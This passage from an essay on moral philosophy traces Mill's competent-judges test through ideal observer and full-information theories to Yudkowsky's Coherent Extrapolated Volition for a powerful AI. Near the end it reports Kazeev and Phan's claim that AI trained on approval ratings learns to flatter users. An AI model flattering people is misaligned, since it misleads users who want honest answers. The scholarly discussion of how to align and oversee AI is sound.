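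Later in the same chapter, Mill says that education and opinion, which have "so vast a power over human character", should teach everyone to associate their own happiness with the general good. He can't then treat the tastes of educated people as evidence about pleasure that their education hasn't influenced. One way to separate skill from indoctrination would be to take people trained in poetry, train them equally thoroughly in a bodily pleasure such as wine-tasting, and then ask which they prefer. If they still chose poetry, training alone could not explain their preference.

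The charge of elitism is partly a complaint about Mill's attitude. Hauskeller points to Mill's book on the French philosopher Auguste Comte, where Mill suggests thinking of humanity as made up only of those who have "played their part worthily in life". Crisp replies that an unpalatable view may still be true, and that Mill isn't telling everyone to take up philosophy. On Mill's theory, people who don't enjoy philosophy gain nothing from it, and forcing them to study it would probably destroy any enjoyment they might have found in it. Gibbs adds that Mill says in *On Liberty* that people differ so much in what pleases them that they need different ways of life to be happy.

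These replies show that Mill would not impose the judges' tastes on anyone, but they don't address how people qualify as judges. If people's work and company can destroy their capacity for higher pleasures, as Mill says, many more factory hands than gentlemen would have been disqualified in Victorian England. Mill meant his remark as a criticism of how people had to live, and he may have been right that long hours destroy a taste for poetry. But judges drawn largely from one class will share that class's reasons for admiring its own amusements, including the wish to stand apart from people who can't afford them.

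### Books, chocolate and the love of variety

Hauskeller and Kristin Schaupp also doubt that experienced people prefer what Mill says they prefer. Hauskeller, who likes Mozart, says he would still sometimes choose sex over *The Magic Flute*, depending on how long he had gone without either and whether he had already paid for the tickets. He argues that if people who know both always chose the intellectual pleasure, most of them would never have sex, because there is always a good book to read. Schaupp, whose argument Saunders reports, similarly says that most people would not give up chocolate even for a greater amount of reading.

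Mill might answer that his judges choose between whole ways of life, not between ways to spend an evening. Hauskeller therefore imagines a fairy godmother who offers him endless sexual pleasure if he never reads another book. He would refuse, but he would almost certainly also refuse every book ever written, with time to read them all, if he had to give up every bodily pleasure. Gibbs thinks most people would likewise choose another year of ordinary human life over a year as a disembodied mind, free to think but without sensations or friends. Refusing to become a pig doesn't show that mental pleasures are better if the same person would also refuse to become a pure intellect.

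A liking for variety can explain both refusals. Suppose a woman gets 10 units of pleasure from her first hour of poetry in an evening and 6 from her second, and 11 from her first hour of push-pin and 6 from her second. With two hours to spend, she gets 16 units from poetry alone, 17 from push-pin alone and 21 from an hour of each. She will refuse to give up poetry for more push-pin. This could be mistaken for a preference for poetry, but she gets more pleasure from push-pin hour for hour, and would refuse just as firmly to give that up.

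Saunders thinks Mill's remarks about becoming a fool or an ignoramus invite this confusion. Comparing each pleasure on its own, as he recommends, removes it. The comparison must still be between amounts of pleasure, not amounts of cake. Saunders notes that any activity tends to give less pleasure as it goes on, so someone who turns down a roomful of cake for one novel may only be predicting that they will tire of the cake. Nobody has a good way of matching the amounts of pleasure. Gibbs asks how long a pleasant conversation must last to equal the pleasure of a glass of brandy, and has no answer.

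Saunders denies that Mill's theory commits him to ranking opera above sex. Sex within a long and loving relationship may engage the higher faculties in a way that a one-night stand does not, and Mill's wife, Harriet Taylor Mill, thought that sex could express what is best in human nature. Even if Mill cared little for sex, he is only one judge, and his preference counts for little if he lacked experience. If the competent judges preferred sex to opera, sex would be the higher pleasure of the two, whatever Mill had expected. On this account the test is not circular, but Mill's "unquestionable fact" about the judges becomes a prediction that they could prove wrong.

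## From competent judges to ideal observers and extrapolated volition

Twentieth-century philosophers asked judges like Mill's harder questions than whether poetry is better than push-pin, and tried to describe those judges without mentioning the verdict they should reach. John Rawls did this for moral judgment in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He asks whether there is a reasonable way to decide whose interests should come first when people's interests conflict. He proposes to collect competent moral judges' verdicts on particular cases, and then to look for principles that lead to the same verdicts.

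Rawls's competent judge has normal intelligence, knows what an average intelligent person knows about the world, and knows the facts of the case. He is reasonable, which means he weighs evidence properly, looks for reasons on both sides, can change his mind and knows his own prejudices. He also has a sympathetic understanding of the interests at stake. Rawls requires only normal intelligence because he thinks moral insight isn't reserved for brilliant people. Rawls also refuses to define competence by what a judge decides or which principles he holds, so an investigator could choose the judges before asking them any moral questions.

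The requirement of sympathy is the hardest to apply in this way. A slave-owner who can't imagine what slavery is like for a slave rightly fails it. But an investigator who already condemns slavery may take the slave-owner's verdict as proof that he lacks sympathy. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, complains more generally that Rawls's results were always more doctrinaire than his method should have allowed.

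Roderick Firth went much further in 1952. His ideal observer theory holds that to call an action right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-ethical fact, can picture all of them vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth specified non-ethical facts to avoid circularity, since an observer who had to know the ethical facts would need to know what is right before he could react. Defining impartiality as ignoring whatever one ought to ignore would also be circular, so Firth instead required the observer to have no interests tied to particular individuals. For example, the observer may want children to thrive, but he can't want this more for his own children than for others.

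Firth accepted that any plausible description of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that we can't tell how such a being would react, or why its reactions should matter to us. He prefers the impartial spectator of Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), a well-informed bystander whom people learn to imagine after finding that real bystanders are often biased or misinformed. But slaveholders could imagine a spectator who is fair to every slaveholder and gives no thought to slaves. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a second stage, in which the spectator considers everyone an action affects, and he regards leaving anyone out as arbitrary. That instruction is surely right, but it is already a moral one, and the spectator's condemnation of slavery depends mostly on it.

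### Each person as her own judge

Full-information accounts of well-being replace the panel with a single judge, the person herself with better information. On these accounts, what is good for her is what she would want for her actual self if she fully understood the lives open to her. The phrase "for her actual self" is needed because her actual and informed selves may need different things. Someone lost in a strange city needs a map, though a fully informed version of her would have no use for one.

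Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains why philosophers moved away from actual desires. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Another person may have no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Sobel says Mill helped inspire the alternative by replacing Bentham's measure of pleasure with the competent judges. He describes the idea behind their test as being that the option a fully acquainted person prefers for its own sake is better for her, whatever else is true of it.

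This is the constitutive reading of Mill, which most of the scholars discussed above reject. Sobel may still be right about Mill's influence, because later philosophers could adopt his test without his reasons for it. Their version also avoids some of the trouble over elitism, because no majority can outvote an individual. If a woman who fully understood poetry would still choose push-pin, push-pin is better for her.

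### Why improve the judge?

In his 2005 article "Why Idealize?", David Enoch asked what entitles these theories to improve the judge. In an example Sobel quotes, Enoch compared the judge to a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, it makes sense to give a judge experience and information if her preference only tracks what is good, but if her preference creates what is good, her uninformed preference should do just as well.

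Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, the obvious answer that informed preferences give more plausible results, but he thinks it isn't enough. A theorist who adjusts the judges until they give acceptable answers seems to have known the answers already. This is close to the circularity objection, except that the theorist chooses qualifications, rather than individual judges, for the results they give. Sobel lists Millgram's 2000 article on Mill among the earlier statements of the complaint. Enoch exempts theories openly offered as revisions of our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that many leading full-information theorists present their accounts that way.

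Sobel answers the rest with the example of an ice-cream test. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we would clean her palate between samples, make sure she was equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste didn't spoil the same flavour every time. We could also run the test double-blind so that nobody could steer it towards a favourite. These precautions assume only that there is a fact about what each flavour tastes like to her, not that one flavour really is the best and her tongue has to detect it. Full information plays the same role when someone compares ways of life. A desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it is, so anyone who bases a person's good on her desires already has a reason to correct the picture.

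This answer justifies improving the judges' information. Even on the constitutive reading, it explains why Mill's judges should have tried both pleasures and should notice how they feel. But it doesn't justify every improvement. Suppose a woman with no ear for music is bored by opera and accurately predicts that she would be bored there again. Sobel's argument gives no reason to set aside her preference for beer, though Mill would disqualify her as a judge. Anyone who wants to give her a musical ear before asking her needs a further reason, and if the reason is that she would then appreciate how good opera is, Enoch's objection applies in full. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch's reply to Sobel, maintains the objection, as its title indicates.

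### The stranger who knows everything

Connie Rosati attacked full-information accounts on different grounds in 1995. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that the wishes of her fully informed self may not. For example, if a person hurts others by telling them their faults, her informed self has to feel for them to understand that hurt. If the actual person has no such feelings, she may care as little about her informed self's wishes as someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-lover would order. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) considers Rosati's related argument that people can have ideals that conflict with their present motives. He replies that their ideals can count among their motives. This reply helps only if the person already wishes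 she were kinder.

Rosati also doubts that the informed self could be a single person. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change anyone's character, but a life of close attention to other people requires feelings that a life of deliberate insensitivity would destroy. To appreciate both lives fully, a judge would have to change so completely between them that no settled personality would remain to prefer either. Ryan's worry about the half-hearted sensualist applies here too, except that one person must now be both the philosopher and the sensualist. Sobel had raised a similar difficulty. Someone who has imagined many first kisses can't then learn what a first kiss is like for a person who has never kissed anyone, and changing the order of the experiences doesn't help.

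Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is puzzling, but not that it is impossible. He also points out that her arguments affect only accounts that require *full* information. An account based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing might escape them. Its judge would also be much closer to Mill's judges, who have only tried both pleasures.

### Extrapolated volition

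The most ambitious judges of this kind come from a proposal about artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what goal to give an AI so powerful that its goal would determine the future. He wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want if people understood more, rather than follow moral principles written down by its programmers, who would probably get some of them wrong.

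Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in another sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of want Fred's volition. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. The AI would model people's minds and predict the effect of such changes, for instance what someone would think after learning new facts and reflecting for a year.

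The third change affects much more than what a person knows. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because Fred would be horrified by it if he became the person he hopes to be.

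The table sets this proposal beside Mill's test.

| | Mill's test | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | People with experience of both pleasures and an equal capacity to enjoy them | All living human beings |
| What changes in them | Nothing | Their knowledge, their reasoning and, where they wish it, their character |
| What the question is | Which of two pleasures they prefer, duty and consequences aside | What they want the AI to do, including how it should consult them in future |
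| What happens when they disagree | The majority decides | Strong and settled wishes count for more, and the AI leaves some matters open |
| Why anyone should accept the result | Only people who know both pleasures can compare them | The programmers have no right to decide for everyone else |

Coherence, in Yudkowsky's sense, depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, confused wish of 60 per cent, and the AI would need wider agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. He was already unsure of these rules when he published them, fearing that too much compromise would make it hard to replace the original procedure with a better one. If people's wishes still conflicted after extrapolation, he thought the AI should accept that humanity wanted nothing in particular and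 should not force an answer.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that better understanding would lead people to agree. They cite Yudkowsky for the idea that everyone's better self would endorse the same objective, so all disagreement is misunderstanding. In their view, societies work because they have ways of settling conflicts that no argument could remove. They are right to warn against expecting much agreement, but Yudkowsky doesn't assume agreement, since he allows for his procedure to fail.

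Yudkowsky claims less authority for his procedure than Mill, who allowed no appeal from his judges. He says the result "has no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He defends the procedure as fair and cautious, which partly protects it from Enoch's challenge, because a fair way of deciding needn't track any independent truth. But he also says that all he can do is take the answer he would give if he knew more and were more the person he wished to be, "and call it the right answer". That sounds much more like a full-information account, and Enoch can again ask why those changes are the ones that count.

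### Choosing the improvements

Yudkowsky disqualifies nobody from judging. When a correspondent suggested that a few wise people might have better goals than the rest, he answered that programmers who defined wisdom and looked for people who fit the definition would be taking over the world by proxy. He also saw that we can't find out what wisdom is by asking what we would call wisdom if we were wiser, because we would already need to know what wisdom is. But we can ask what we would call wisdom if we knew more and thought faster, and then ask the people we would have become the same question.

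Including everyone doesn't stop the designer from influencing the result, though. In the earlier example, 480 of 1,000 people prefer poetry and 520 prefer push-pin, and 300 on each side can't enjoy the other pleasure. If we teach the 300 push-pin players to enjoy poetry and 200 of them change sides, poetry wins by 680 votes to 320. If we instead teach the 300 poetry readers to enjoy push-pin and 200 of them change sides, push-pin wins by 720 to 280. Doing both brings back the original 480 and 520. Everyone votes in all three cases, but whoever chooses the improvements can choose the winner, as Mill could by choosing whom to exclude.

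Yudkowsky's main protection is that the improvements are supposed to come from the people themselves. Fred loses his hatred because he wants to lose it. This is better than an improvement imposed from outside, but upbringing shapes people's ideals as much as their tastes. A factory hand who learned at school to be ashamed of push-pin may wish he were the sort of man who reads Milton, and the extrapolation would then count him as preferring poetry. The class bias that critics find in Mill's panel would enter through the man's own wishes.

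Yudkowsky recognises that his procedure could give results he would hate. He considers a case where only 20 per cent of people care about kindness, even after extrapolation, and the other 80 per cent vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He refuses to rule this out in advance, because someone who adjusts the procedure until it "comes out 'right'" might as well abandon it. A defender of Mill would welcome this clear rejection of rigged panels. But Yudkowsky also allows the programmers to stop and try something else, such as an idealised human being with a push towards altruism. He calls it gerrymandering to search through solutions for one that suits the programmer, and proposes a limit of about three tries. Choosing one result out of three gives the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence, while choosing one out of sixteen would give them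 4. The limit reduces the rigging but doesn't prevent it, since one of the three tries may produce exactly what the programmers were hoping for.

How far to extrapolate is another choice. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They would want him to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. They would also want him to extrapolate far enough for everyone to see the truth of Islam. Mill was just as confident that people who knew both kinds of pleasure would choose the higher kind. Yudkowsky also concedes that different reasonable starting points might lead to different results, each best by its own standard, and he is content with any that gives people a good place to live. Someone who expects to lose under one result and win under another will care more about who picks the starting point.

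### Judges nobody can ask

Mill's judges are living people, so an investigator can ask them what they prefer. The comparison with extrapolated volition fails here because nobody can question a version of humanity that has known more and reflected for longer. The AI can only predict what that humanity would say. Sobel argues that someone who wanted to rig a theory would be unlikely to choose full information, because nobody can tell what fully informed people would want. The same ignorance makes it hard to catch a mistaken or dishonest prediction.

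Yudkowsky recognises the danger among human beings. He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement should be final, and nobody should trust a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over Fred's protests. An AI might need to go beyond what present people would accept, so Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But the Last Judge would be no wiser than the rest of us. Yudkowsky compares the judge to an American of 1800 looking at the year 2000, who might be glad that slavery had ended but disgusted by interracial marriage. A refusal might therefore mean that the prediction was wrong, or only that the judge's values hadn't developed that far. With Mill's panel, we can at least give a doubtful judge more experience and ask again.

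Two works of 2026 keep the idea that people's considered wishes matter more than their immediate ones, but neither asks an AI to extrapolate what humanity would want. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject the practice of training AI on whatever answers people rate highly. They argue that people say they want honesty but tend to reward a system that agrees with them. They propose instead a fixed minimum standard, that an AI should be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for law. They say people want this when they reflect on the AI they would like to deal with, and they list the limits of coherent extrapolated volition among the objections they answer.

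Kazeev and Phan's account of flattery resembles Mill's account of weakness of will, but it has better support because people do report wanting honesty. They also want to judge accuracy by forecasting scores rather than approval. Such scores can show whether a system is accurate, but not whether people would, on reflection, always choose accuracy over comfort. Kazeev and Phan reject some values outright, including those of places where bribery is an ordinary way to get things done. Someone from such a place who reflected carefully and still preferred an AI that helped with bribes would be like the woman who knows both poetry and push-pin and calmly prefers push-pin.

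Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to help people flourish without imposing an idealised picture of the good life. They separate "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". One user may authorise the system to bring her actions into line with her longer-term goals, while another may prefer a system that simply follows instructions. The first user might ask it to keep her to an hour of poetry on Saturdays, and it could ask her on Sunday whether she was glad of it. The judge is then once again someone who can answer for herself. But Laukkonen and colleagues leave her to decide whether she wants guidance at all, and she has to do so with the tastes and ideals she already has.
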